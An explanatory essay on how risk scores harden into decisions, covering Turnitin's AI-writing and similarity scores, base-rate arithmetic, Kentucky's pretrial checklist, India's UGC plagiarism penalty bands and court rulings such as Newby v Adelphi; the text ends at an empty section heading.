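# How risk scores become decisions: plagiarism scores, credit scores and pretrial risk assessments

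## What a risk score says and when it becomes a decision

A risk score is a number that an instrument, usually software or a checklist, assigns to a person or document to rank cases or state a probability. Lenders apply scores to loan applicants, courts to people awaiting trial, and universities to student essays. Turnitin, which sells software for checking student writing, tells instructors in its guide *Using the AI Writing Report* that its AI detection "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". In November 2024 a professor at Adelphi University in New York reported a first-year student whose essay had scored 100%, and wrote that artificial intelligence had produced it. Thirteen days later the university notified the student that he was responsible for a violation.

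The facts come from Marber (2026), the judge who annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. But according to Newsday, Adelphi told the court that the professor had also drawn on ten years of grading and on the content of the essay, and that Turnitin was reliable and accurate. So there is a dispute over whether the score settled the case or only contributed to it, and the same dispute comes up wherever institutions use scores.

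### From data to decision

Different people control the steps that lead from data to a decision. The score's maker picks the data and builds the score. Someone then picks a cutoff, the score at which the treatment of a case changes. A rule may attach a recommendation to each side of the cutoff, such as "release without money bail". The decision is the act that changes a person's position, such as a penalty, a refusal or a detention. An override is a decision by an authorised person that goes against the score or its recommendation.

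Kentucky's bail system separated the score, the recommendation and the decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes this system, and distinguishes predictions from recommendations because one prediction can support many recommendations. The state's Pretrial Services agency built a checklist that turned a defendant's criminal history, current charge and a few personal facts into points. From June 2011, the recommendation under state law was release without money bail for anyone with fewer than 14 points. A judge made the decision and could override the recommendation by giving the pretrial officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

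Marber's ruling in the Adelphi case mentions no rule that attached a consequence to a score of 100% or any other value, so the decision to turn the score into an accusation seems to have been the professor's own. Turnitin makes no finding of misconduct, but it does set one cutoff before the instructor sees the result. It shows an asterisk instead of a percentage for results from 1% to 19%, because its tests found more false positives in that range. An instructor therefore gets a percentage and highlighted passages for an essay at 20%, but neither for an essay at 19%.

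### What the percentage measures

Calibration is the most useful property a score can have. When a score is calibrated, about 20% of the cases given a probability of 20% turn out positive, so users can read the number literally. But a number with a percent sign may not be a probability. According to *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), "98% AI-generated" could mean the chance that a language model wrote the essay, the fraction of sentences that look machine-made, a percentile in some reference collection, or a raw model output rescaled to resemble a probability.

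Turnitin's AI-writing score is the percentage of a document's prose sentences that the software classes as likely AI-generated. Its older similarity score, the percentage of a text that matches text in a database, is a separate number. The AI-writing score of 100% at Adelphi meant that every sentence the software could assess fell into that class, not that the result was certain. Similarly, a score of 40% does not mean a 40% chance that the student cheated. To turn the score into a probability, someone would have to find out how often essays with that score actually came from a model.

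### Why a low false positive rate does not make a flag near-certain

The false positive rate is the share of innocent or harmless cases that the instrument flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the property it looks for. How likely a flag is to be correct depends as much on the base rate as on the false positive rate, but people often mistakenly treat a flag as nearly conclusive because the false positive rate is low.

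Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 85% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. These rates resemble what Turnitin (2023) told customers at launch, when it expected to miss up to 15% of AI-written text with a false positive rate below 1%. They are only illustrative, because Turnitin's 15% referred to text, not whole essays. If 10% of the essays are AI-written, the detector correctly flags 850 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human-written essays, so about 10% of the flagged students are innocent. If only 2% are AI-written, it correctly flags 170 of 200 and wrongly flags 98 of 9,800, so about 37% of the flagged students are innocent.

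| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Innocent share of flagged students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 50 | about 1% |
| 10% | 850 | 90 | about 10% |
| 2% | 170 | 98 | about 37% |

The detector in every row has the same 1% chance of flagging an honest student. A misconduct panel needs to know the chance that a flagged student is honest, which depends on the share of all students who are honest. These two chances differ more when the detector is less accurate. Schnell considers a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human-written and AI-written essays, and finds that only about 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of essays are AI-written.

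Turnitin's launch document conflated the two quantities. Alongside the error rates above, it stated that the company flags text only when it is "98% sure" that AI wrote it. Error rates alone cannot support that claim. In the worked example, 98% of flags would be right only if at least 37% of the essays were AI-written. Even if the false positive rate were halved to 0.5%, at least about 22% of the essays would have to be AI-written.

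Nobody knows the true base rate of AI writing in a given class. Kuykendall (2023) reported in *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* that Turnitin had flagged 3.3% of 65 million papers as mostly AI writing. That figure includes false alarms, excludes any AI writing the detector missed, and dates from the first months after launch.

The false positive rate isn't a fixed property of the software either. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants submitted before the release of ChatGPT, so any flags could be treated as false. The detectors rarely gave these essays the plain label "AI". But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers relaxed its confidence requirement and also counted its "mixed" label as AI use. A published 1% therefore holds for a particular cutoff and a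 particular body of writing. Turnitin reported in 2023 that its detector gave different results in real-world use than in its laboratory. It then ran 800,000 papers from before ChatGPT through the detector, which is how it found the problem with scores under 20%.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering cannot bring the false positive rate to zero for any detector that sees only a single text and catches a useful share of AI writing. The assessor does not know how the individual student writes, and some students' prose overlaps with what models produce. Schnell gives the simplest version of this limit. If human and AI essays are equally common, even an ideal detector has an average error of ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce texts with identical probabilities and 1 when no text could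 come from both. The formula gives the minimum average error, but it does not by itself establish how large that minimum is for current models and real students. If the overlap is small, detection can still be very good.

A calibrated probability becomes inaccurate when the base rate, or mix of cases, changes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves how to correct it, assuming that only the mix has changed and not what each kind of case looks like. Suppose a detector calibrated on a collection that is half human and half AI gives an essay a 98% probability of being AI-written, which is odds of 49 to 1. In a class where 2% of essays are AI-written, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of even. Multiplying the two gives even odds, so the correct probability for the same essay is 50%. In a class where 10% of essays are AI-written, it is about 84%.

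### Why a probability does not choose an action

Suppose the university has a correct probability, p, that a student broke the rules. It still has to decide what to do, and for that it needs a view on how bad each kind of error is. Let *a* be the cost of punishing an innocent student and *b* the cost of letting a guilty one go, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Punishing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × *a*, because it goes wrong only if the student is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × *b*. Punishing is the cheaper course when

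p > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

This is the expected-cost rule for a cutoff, a simple case of the one Elkan sets out. If both errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a wrongful penalty is nine times as bad as a missed offence, the cutoff is 90%, and at ten times as bad it is about 91%. In the worked example with a base rate of 10%, a flag is right 90.4% of the time, which is enough to justify a penalty at the nine-to-one ratio but not at ten-to-one. At a base rate of 2%, a flag is right 63% of the time, so punishing on the flag alone is justified only if a wrongful penalty is less than twice as bad as a missed offence, a view few universities would state publicly.

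The right cutoff for a score depends as much on the action that follows as on the chance of error. Asking innocent students how they wrote an essay harms them much less than giving them a misconduct record, so a much lower score can justify asking.

The rule can also require acting against someone who is probably innocent. Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card purchase. He assumes that a wrongful refusal costs $20 in annoyance, stopping a fraud is worth $20, an approved fraud costs the whole amount, and an approved honest purchase earns 2%. The bank should then refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase once it passes about 4%. Just above either threshold, the customer is very likely honest, but refusal is still the rational choice given the bank's estimate of the costs, which the customer might not share.

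Whoever sets the cutoff decides how to weigh these harms, which the score doesn't measure. Any cutoff implies a weighting, even if nobody discussed one. Acting only at a calibrated 80% or above, for example, treats a wrongful action as four times as bad as a missed case. Kentucky made such a policy choice when it set its cutoff at 14 points. Albright calculates that a legislature wanting to preserve the judges' existing rate of release without money bail would have set it at 4.

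*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that users of a calibrated score know how to move the cutoff when the consequences of errors or the base rate change. Users of an uncalibrated score can still rank cases, but they have no principled way to decide where in the ranking a penalty should begin without collecting outcomes and testing.

### Honest descriptions and the signs of hardening

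An instrument is honestly described if its maker publicly states how the score can be wrong and what people should not do with it. This is a modest standard, since it does not require the score to be accurate or anyone to read the statement. Turnitin meets it, though its messages have been mixed. Chechitelli, writing as the company's chief product officer in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, said that Turnitin makes no determination of misconduct, but also that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". An instructor could take either message from the post. Some customers include the limit in their own guidance. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, for example, tells staff that a high score is not proof of misconduct.

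Hardening is the shift by which a score offered as one piece of evidence comes to settle the decision in practice. It can happen with no change in any written policy, so one has to look for it in outcomes and files. Four signs are observable:

- Outcomes jump at a cutoff. Cases just above and just below the line are nearly alike, so a sharp difference in treatment suggests that the line produced it. The inference fails if something else also changes there, as Albright found at the Kentucky cutoff, where she had to subtract a jump that existed before the recommendations began.
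- Decisions nearly always match the score. A low override rate is suggestive, but people and instruments can also agree because both are right. It is more telling if decision-makers used to disagree with one another and stopped when the score arrived, or if they follow it even where they hold strong evidence against it.
- The burden of proof moves to the person scored. The Adelphi professor, who had expected the integrity office to reach its own view, emailed the student that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". That was his impression of the procedure, though the sequence of notices in the ruling fits it.
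- Records state the score as the finding. The professor's report went from a score of 100% to the conclusion that artificial intelligence had produced the essay. Schnell separates the inferences that such a sentence compresses: that a text resembles machine output, that a machine was its source, that a particular student used the machine, and that this use broke a rule. The student said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and denied that AI had written the essay, which leaves the last two steps open even if the detector was right about the text.

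The last two signs can be identified from a single file, but identifying the others requires many cases. The Adelphi ruling concerns one case, so it cannot show whether the university's decisions generally followed the score.

Following a score closely can be reasonable. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that someone who has only a calibrated score can do no better than apply the expected-cost cutoff every time. Even people with more information often do worse than the instrument. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues that handing bail decisions to a predictive algorithm could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. No court system has tested this by taking the decisions away from judges, but the estimate is a serious reason not to count every override as a safeguard. Following a score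 closely becomes a problem when the score does not measure what the decision requires, when nobody weighed the possible errors when setting the cutoff, or when the decision-maker has relevant evidence but doesn't read it.

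## Text-similarity scores and India's plagiarism penalty bands

Universities had software for finding copied text long before they had AI detectors, and its output is easier to check. A similarity report shows each matching passage next to its source, so a reader can compare the two. The reader still has to judge whether the match is misconduct. The similarity score at the top of the report omits everything needed for that judgment, but regulators and universities have written the score into their rules.

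### How software produces the percentage

A matching service converts the submitted file to plain text, then looks for the same strings of words in a large collection of other texts. A common method cuts every text into short, overlapping runs of words and searches for runs that two texts share. However, *Plagiarism Detection and Intertextuality Software* (Anson and Kruse, 2023) points out that companies don't usually disclose their algorithms to users. The software highlights each match, links it to a source and reports the highlighted share of the document as a percentage.

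The score therefore depends on the collection as well as the document. According to Anson and Kruse, Turnitin searches web pages and every student paper ever submitted to it, but cannot reach print-only works or internet material behind paywalls. Instructors choose which databases to search for each assignment. The collection also changes over time. Pandita and Singh (2019), in *Regulations to Prevent Plagiarism in Higher Education in India*, write that the score sometimes goes up when an author revises a manuscript and scans it again, because the company has added a database or because an archive that was offline during the first scan is back.

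Much of the text the software highlights is harmless, such as quotations, reference-list entries, stock phrases and the long names of institutions. The software cannot distinguish a properly referenced match from a plagiarised one. Users can switch on filters that exclude quotations, bibliographies or short matches, which lowers the score.

For example, a 5,000-word literature review might contain 700 words of quotations, all in quotation marks and with their sources named, 600 words of references and 100 words of stock phrases that occur elsewhere. A 2,500-word essay might contain a 150-word paragraph copied from a website without acknowledgement and 50 words of matching references.

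| | Properly cited review | Essay with a copied paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words, no filters | 1,400 of 5,000 | 200 of 2,500 |
| Similarity score | 28% | 8% |
| Matching words, quotations and references left out | 100 of 3,700 | 150 of 2,450 |
| Similarity score | about 3% | about 6% |

Without filters, the honest review scores more than three times as high as the essay. Two settings reverse the order, though the texts are the same. Even the filtered scores are a poor guide, because they differ by only three percentage points when one author did nothing wrong and the other copied a whole paragraph. Anyone who read the highlighted passages would quickly see the difference.

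### What the score can and cannot show

Turnitin also tells instructors that a high similarity score does not automatically mean plagiarism and a low one does not rule it out. A student who buys an essay, or rewords copied text with a program called a "content spinner", may score low. The company asks instructors to look at how the student used the sources, whether the citations follow the required format, and whether the work fits what the student has written before. It expects matches in research writing but not in creative or reflective writing, so a score that is normal for one assignment can be unusual for another. Turnitin also claims that longer assignments tend to score higher because they contain more text. More text does not by itself raise a percentage, although longer assignments may well contain more quotation.

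Independent testers have found that text-similarity tools both flag legitimate text and miss copying. The most thorough comparison that Anson and Kruse know of is by Foltýnek and colleagues, who in 2020 ran 15 systems on texts in Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages, including paraphrased, translated and otherwise disguised plagiarism. Anson and Kruse warn that such results soon go out of date because companies keep updating their tools. They also quote Weber-Wulff, who tested publicly available tools every year and reported in 2019 that many flagged common phrases, institutional names and even reference entries. The tools missed copying when the source did not exist in digital form or contained spelling errors, and often when the author had translated the material or combined several sources. Newer tools may catch more disguised copying, but better matching alone cannot establish whether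 an author has given proper credit.

### The Indian penalty bands

India's University Grants Commission (UGC) sets standards for the country's universities. Its July 2018 regulations, *Promotion of Academic Integrity and Prevention of Plagiarism in Higher Educational Institutions*, attach penalties directly to ranges of similarity. They cover theses, dissertations and research publications by students, faculty, researchers and staff, but not coursework, essays or exam scripts.

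The regulations define plagiarism in two ways. The list of definitions describes it as the practice of taking someone else's work or idea and passing it off as one's own. Regulation 8 divides plagiarism into levels "for the purpose of its definition", based only on similarity percentages. Regulation 12 sets out the penalties.

| Similarity | Thesis or dissertation | Research publication |
|---|---|---|
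| Up to 10% (Level 0) | No penalty | No penalty |
| Above 10% to 40% (Level 1) | Student must submit a revised version within a set time of at most six months | Author must withdraw the manuscript |
| Above 40% to 60% (Level 2) | Student may not submit a revised version for one year | Withdrawal, loss of one annual pay increment, no new research or master's students for two years |
| Above 60% (Level 3) | University cancels the student's registration for the programme | Withdrawal, loss of two successive increments, no new research or master's students for three years |

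A repeat offender receives the penalty for the next level up, and a faculty member who repeats a Level 3 offence can face suspension or dismissal. If plagiarism is discovered after a degree has been awarded, the university suspends the degree for a period that a panel recommends.

In an 80,000-word thesis, 10% is 8,000 words, which can be a whole chapter, and matching text of that length carries no penalty. A candidate with 48,000 matching words, or 60%, must wait a year to resubmit, while one with 48,001 loses their registration. Because scores can change between scans, the penalty for a thesis near a cutoff may depend on the day someone ran the check.

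When universities measure similarity, UGC requires them to exclude quoted work that has the necessary permission or attribution, along with references, bibliographies, tables of contents, prefaces and acknowledgements. They must also exclude generic terms, laws, and standard symbols and equations. A note also excludes common knowledge and coincidental terms of up to 14 consecutive words. With these exclusions, the review in the example above would drop from Level 1 to Level 0 if it were a dissertation. The essay would be at Level 0 either way.

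Software can strip out a bibliography, but a person has to decide whether a quotation is adequately attributed or a phrase is common knowledge. Pandita and Singh argue that only a subject expert or supervisor can apply the exclusions. The percentage the regulations call for is therefore what remains after someone has read the matches, and it may differ a good deal from the score the software reports.

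The 14-word note is also ambiguous. A narrow reading lets an assessor ignore only short matches that are coincidental, but a university could set its software to ignore every match of up to 14 words. An author could then copy a page, change every fifteenth word and score 0%, if the software ends a match at each altered word. The same note allows no similarities in the abstract, hypothesis, results or conclusions, but UGC set no separate penalty for breaking this rule, so a thesis with 9% similarity, all of it in the results, still falls in the band that carries no penalty.

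UGC's list of exclusions doesn't mention the author's own earlier publications, although doctoral candidates often build chapters from articles they have already published. The text those chapters share with the articles isn't plagiarism in the sense of taking *someone else's* work, but it counts toward the similarity percentage and could put an honest candidate in Level 2 or 3.

### How much room the panels have

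A score is not supposed to lead to a penalty by itself. Anyone in the university who suspects plagiarism "with appropriate proof" reports it to a departmental panel of three: the head of department, a senior academic from outside the department and a person who knows the software. The panel has 45 days to investigate and recommend a penalty. A four-member institutional panel, with one member from outside the university, then reviews the case within another 45 days. It also hears cases started by the university's authorities or arising from an examiner's findings. Both panels must follow the principles of natural justice, which in Indian law include a fair hearing. The university may impose a penalty only after misconduct "has been established without doubt" and the accused has exhausted all appeals.

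This high standard of proof gives the panels a good deal of power over the finding. A panel that reads the matches and concludes that a candidate credited every source can rule that there was no misconduct, whatever the percentage. It can also lower the percentage by applying the exclusions carefully.

The panels decide whether there was plagiarism, but they have much less discretion over the penalty once they have found it. The departmental panel assesses the level of plagiarism and recommends penalties "accordingly". The institutional panel can revise that recommendation "with due justification", but the regulations do not mention intent, inexperience or the importance of the copied passage as reasons for a lighter or heavier penalty. The institutional panel "shall impose" a penalty according to severity, which the levels measure by similarity percentage alone. The regulations also give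 the panels no express power to punish deliberate copying that stays within 10%.

Universities can also remove the first of these decisions. The University of Hyderabad adopted the regulations for MPhil and PhD theses submitted from January 2019 and told its researchers that, as a consequence, it would permit "a similarity index of 10% only". That sentence of the circular does not mention exclusions or a panel, and a limit on submission hardly needs a panel. Nobody accuses a candidate whose thesis scores 14% of anything, so there is no hearing, standard of proof or appeal, and the candidate has to lower the score. This is hardening in the sense of the previous section. The regulations did not require it, because 10% is only the level above which proven plagiarism is penalised.

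### The case for fixed bands, and the critics

The bands leave universities little discretion, which is a sensible response if the problem is that institutions protect their own people. A professor who has copied half an article can more easily persuade a sympathetic committee to be lenient under a vague standard than under a rule that sets a two-year ban on taking new students. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research magazine, reports that the vice-chancellor of Pondicherry University resigned in 2016 after the discovery that a book of hers contained long extracts from other works. It also quotes an editorial in the Hindustan Times, an Indian newspaper, complaining that universities did not want to "rock the boat" by punishing plagiarists.

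Jabir (2026), in *Plagiarism Consequences in Indian Academic Research*, defends the percentages because they don't require a university to prove intent. In his reading, the criminal penalties in India's copyright law apply only to deliberate infringement, while the UGC rules also punish careless citation above the permitted limit. This makes cases easier to decide, and a panel without a specialist in the candidate's field can at least agree on a number. But relying on a percentage is hard to reconcile with the requirement to establish misconduct without doubt, unless exceeding the percentage is itself the misconduct.

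The argument from equal treatment is that two candidates at 35% should receive the same penalty wherever they study. UGC fixed the percentages but let each university approve its own software, and different databases produce different scores for the same thesis. Pandita and Singh wanted UGC to shortlist three or four tools and reject reports from any other. The variation may be smaller in practice, because INFLIBNET, a UGC centre, was already offering a detection service to recognised universities. Even with identical software, though, two documents with the same score can contain different amounts of plagiarism. Pandita and Singh compare a document with 10% similarity in text that should be original with another that has 25% similarity in quotations, references and other excluded material. Someone has to read both reports to see that only the first document contains plagiarism.

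They also complain that the rules are too lenient. Theft is theft, they argue, and a regulator that sets no penalty below 10% permits some of it. They would keep the allowance for students and beginning scholars but apply zero tolerance to senior academics. This is hard to reconcile with their first complaint, that similarity is not plagiarism. If that is right, a 10% similarity score does not mean that 10% of the text was stolen, and zero tolerance would punish people for citing their sources. The first complaint is stronger, and it is a reason not to use any percentage, including zero, as a measure of guilt.

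Deterrence is harder to judge, because the best evidence concerns a warning about detection rather than a published scale of penalties. Anson and Kruse describe a 2011 study by Youmans, who told half the students in two sections of a psychology course that their papers would go through Turnitin and didn't tell the rest. The warned students plagiarised no less. In a follow-up, Youmans explained to students how the software worked, and again found no reduction. He suspected that students were struggling to use sources properly and borrowed text without meaning to, in which case a threat wouldn't help much. Doctoral candidates with years of work at stake may also respond differently from students writing a course paper.

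A fixed percentage is easiest to defend as a trigger for reading the similarity report. The Level 1 penalty for a thesis comes close to that, since revising a chapter is much less serious for a student than having their registration cancelled. The higher bands are harder to defend. A thesis with more than 60% similarity after proper exclusions will usually have serious problems, but a panel that has read enough to apply those exclusions also knows what the problems are and no longer needs the percentage to choose a penalty.

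### Writing to the number

The regulations require universities to give researchers access to the checking software, and they require every student to declare that an approved tool has checked the thesis. An author can therefore scan a draft, reword the highlighted passages and scan again until the score is low enough to meet the cutoff. Rewording lowers the score whether or not the author credits the source.

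Pandita and Singh recommend checking of this kind, down to 0% similarity, so that individuals escape penalties, institutions avoid embarrassment and the panels have no cases to hear. This advice is strange because they also insist that similarity and plagiarism are different. A thesis that engages closely with other people's work should match some of it. Once candidates routinely revise their work to lower the score, a low score may reflect either original writing or careful rewording. Pandita and Singh give no figures on how many authors do this, or on how often panels depart from the bands, so the size of the effect is unknown.

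The 2018 bands are probably still in force, although news reports in 2026 suggested that the rules had changed. NDTV's *University Body Introduces Tougher Curbs On AI Misuse And Plagiarism* described "stricter regulations" in June, but the bands and thesis penalties it listed were those of 2018. The one addition it reported was that supervisors who oversaw serious or repeated plagiarism could lose the right to take new doctoral students. Live Hindustan's *पीएचडी थीसिस में AI दिखा तो लौटाई जाएगी*, a Hindi report of the same story, added that candidates could use AI for routine tasks and grammar if they disclosed it, but not to produce findings, summaries or data analysis. Neither outlet cited a notification amending the 2018 text. SuperKalam's *Draft Rules on Generative AI in Research* (2026) said in August that UGC was still finalising its AI guidelines and that the 2018 panels continued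 to apply, but it is an article on an exam-coaching site and so weak evidence.

Some universities have also applied the 10% limit to AI-generated text. Millennium Post's *CU plans 10% cap on AI use in PhD thesis* reported that Calcutta University intended to reject any thesis in which software attributed more than 10% of the text to AI, subject to approval by its governing Syndicate. It also reported that Jawaharlal Nehru University and the University of Delhi already rejected papers above that limit. The general secretary of Calcutta's teachers' association wanted a lower limit and called AI use "such plagiarism". In February, Patrika's *AI 'Copy-Paste' Lands PhD Students in Trouble* (2026) reported that UGC had returned dozens of theses from a university in Bihar after checks found more than 40% AI content and plagiarism, apparently counting the two together. If the report is right, UGC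 also departed from the 2018 procedure, in which the university's own panels decide.

A 10% limit is harder to defend for AI text than for copied text. A candidate who disputes a similarity score can open the listed sources and show that the matches are quotations, but an AI-writing score has no sources to check. Turnitin's detector also gives no exact figure below 20%, so a university that relied on it could not tell a thesis at 9% from one at 11%.

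## AI-writing scores in university misconduct cases

Turnitin's AI-writing percentage may be based on only a small part of a document. The software assesses only prose sentences in longer passages and is unreliable on bullet points, tables, code and annotated bibliographies. It gives a score only if the document contains at least 300 words of suitable prose. A 3,000-word lab report made up mostly of tables could therefore score 100% based on 400 words. For English texts, the score also counts sentences that the software classifies as AI-written and then disguised with a paraphrasing tool or a "bypasser", a program meant to get machine-written text past detectors.

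Even a correct score doesn't show that a student broke a rule, because some assignments allow AI. In May 2023 Turnitin reported that 3.5% of the 38.5 million submissions it had processed scored 80% or more, and noted that teachers had permitted or even required AI for some of them. The University of Technology Sydney's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) gives a similar caution about the company's newer figures, in which 10% of the Australian submissions Turnitin counted scored above 80%.

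### The launch claims and the hidden low scores

Turnitin (2023) switched the detector on that April for more than 10,700 institutions and 2.1 million educators. It presented the score as a way to decide whether work needed "further review, inquiry or discussion with the student". Vanderbilt University complained in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) that it had less than 24 hours' notice and, at first, no way to turn the feature off.

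eSchool News' *Turnitin Turns On AI Writing Detection Capabilities for Educators and Institutions* (2023), a version of the press release, said that Turnitin flags text only when it is "98 percent sure". Error rates alone could not support that claim, for the reasons given in the first section, and others repeated it less precisely. EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* said that the tool "works with 98 percent confidence". The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* said that if the tool reports 40% AI text, "it is 98% confident that is the case". This adds a new mistake by applying the 98% to the total, when it was a threshold for flagging passages.

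Seven weeks after launch, Turnitin estimated that people had written about 4 of every 100 sentences its software highlighted, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% figure. More than half of those wrongly highlighted sentences were next to real AI writing, so the 4% mostly reflects errors where human and AI writing meet in mixed documents. The false positive rate for whole documents is a better measure of the risk to a student who wrote every word. Turnitin put that rate below 1%, but only for documents scoring above 20%.

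Turnitin considered hiding scores under 20%, but educators objected that this would take away information and their opportunity to exercise academic judgment. The company instead kept the numbers and put an asterisk beside them, then removed the numbers and the highlighting in July 2024. Hiding the scores protects students better than a warning does, because a warning helps only if the instructor reads it and acts on it, but nobody can use a 12% score to accuse a student if the software never displays it. The drawback is that a score of 20% now looks like one the company vouches for.

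### *Newby v Adelphi University*

Turnitin's warning against relying on the score alone helps only if someone at the university investigates further. In the Adelphi case, the professor expected the integrity office to do that, but the office adopted the professor's conclusion.

Orion Newby has a diagnosis of autism and was in a support programme for students with such conditions. A tutor from the programme helped him with the essay, which he submitted for a world civilisation course on 7 November 2024. The professor gave it a zero ten days later but did not meet Newby to ask about it until three days after that. The professor filed his report the day they met, citing the score of 100% and concluding that AI had produced the essay. He recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity. Newby objected in writing the same day and included results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and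 ZeroGPT, which his parents had run. He said the results showed a 0% chance of AI writing.

On 3 December the academic integrity officer notified Newby that the professor "has found you responsible" for violating the university's code, as Marber quotes the notice. The university had adopted the accuser's report as its finding, and the judgment describes no inquiry in between. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for courses. The penalty was light, but his parents hired a lawyer when they learned that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

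The notice surprised the professor too. The next day he sent Newby the email about a system that "defaults you as responsible" and suggested a short reply restating that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed on 5 December, arguing that he had not had a fair hearing or an adviser. The officer who had issued the notice rejected the appeal two days later. He wrote that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found that the professor's evidence and reasoning met the university's standards.

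New York courts largely defer to private universities in disciplinary matters, asking only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. Marber found against Adelphi on both counts. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation so badly that the finding had no rational basis. The university had also denied Newby an adviser, which its code of conduct guaranteed. The integrity officer had not considered the results from the two other detectors, although the code required a meaningful opportunity to be heard. Newby's appeal was not meaningful either, because it went to the official who had made the original decision.

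The argument based on the email is the weakest of these. In the passages Marber quotes, the professor corrects his understanding of the procedure and suggests what Newby might write, but does not say he has changed his mind about the essay. Newby's lawyers read the email generously when they called it a disavowal. The argument about procedural failings is more convincing, and it would hold whatever the evidence was.

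The court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. It did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, whether a university may rely on one, or who wrote the essay. Marber held that the officer should have considered the two contrary results, but not that they were correct or more reliable than Turnitin's. CBS News reported that the court "found that he did not use artificial intelligence to cheat", but the judgment contains no such finding. A university could comply with the judgment and keep using the detector if it allowed advisers, read what students submit and sent appeals to someone else. The ruling also has limited force as precedent because New York's Supreme Court, despite its name, is a trial court.

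Like Adelphi, the University of Houston-Downtown sent an appeal back to someone with a stake in the original decision. FOX 26 Houston's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* describes a student who failed a music course over alleged AI use. He appealed first to the professor who had accused him and then to the department chair, and both rejected his appeal. A committee of four deans then ruled for him because it doubted that the evidence was reliable and consistent. The broadcaster does not report whether the professor had used a detector, but the case suggests that appeals work better when they reach people outside the department.

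### A dismissal upheld without the detector

On 29 October 2026 Dubai's Court of Cassation, the emirate's highest court, upheld a university's dismissal of a master's student over his thesis. The newspaper Gulf News reported the case in *Dubai court upholds student's dismissal over AI-generated thesis misconduct* (Ali, 2026). In February 2024 an investigator from Birmingham Law School concluded that the student, who was studying international dispute resolution law, had generated parts of the thesis with AI and copied other material without proper acknowledgement. The university dismissed him, and he sued for reinstatement and 100,000 dirhams in compensation.

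The Court of Appeal appointed an expert, who found fabricated or inaccurate legal references in the thesis, including court rulings that did not exist or that the student had presented incorrectly. In his last appeal, the student argued that the detectors' results were too unreliable to prove anything against him. The Court of Cassation answered that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence.

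So the student could have been right about detectors and still lost. Anyone with access to the law reports can check whether a ruling exists. A law student who cites a nonexistent ruling has a serious problem whether he or a language model invented it, and the university doesn't need to prove who wrote the sentences around it. The professor's report in the Adelphi case, as Marber describes it, contained no evidence of this kind. The two courts' decisions are compatible because neither court decided how accurate detectors are.

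### Universities that switched the detector off

Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, four months after its launch. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that with a false positive rate of 1%, the detector could have wrongly labelled around 750 of them as partly AI-written. This figure is a projection, because the detector did not exist in 2022, though people often cite it as a count of wrongly flagged students. Vanderbilt also used a rate of exactly 1%, whereas Turnitin claimed "less than 1%". Still, the calculation shows that even a small error rate could mean about two wrong flags a day at one university. Vanderbilt's other main objection was that Turnitin would say only that its software looks for patterns common in AI writing, without saying what they are. This makes a flag hard for a student to rebut.

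Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), the memo announcing this to instructors, lists six other large US research universities that had banned the detector's use in academic integrity cases, including Berkeley and the University of Washington.

Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), issued in August by a working group at the Canadian university, recommends that instructors avoid all AI detectors. The group was also preparing a recommendation to disable Turnitin's. The advisory reports that the University of Waterloo dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025 after it scored human-written text as 100% AI-generated in internal tests. A score of 100%, like the one at Adelphi, can therefore be wrong.

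Mount Royal decides misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the university must show that misconduct is more likely than not. The working group argues that a detector score cannot meet this standard. It relies partly on *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026), which makes the base-rate argument from the first section and finds that the chance of a flag being right can be below 50% or above 95%. This supports a slightly different conclusion from the working group's, which is that a score may well meet the standard in a class where AI use is common, but the university doesn't know how common it is in a given class.

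The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector. In its guidance, the university responds that much of the debate about false positives concerns free online detectors known to be poor, and that critics wrongly assume high scores automatically lead to allegations. Both points are fair to a degree, but the second depends on what staff do with the scores.

In early 2026, the University of New England in Australia divided its assessments into learning tasks, in which students may use AI without restriction, and assurance tasks, which they complete under controlled conditions. Neither kind of task needs an AI-writing detector, so the university turned its detector off on 18 February.

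### Rules that require other evidence

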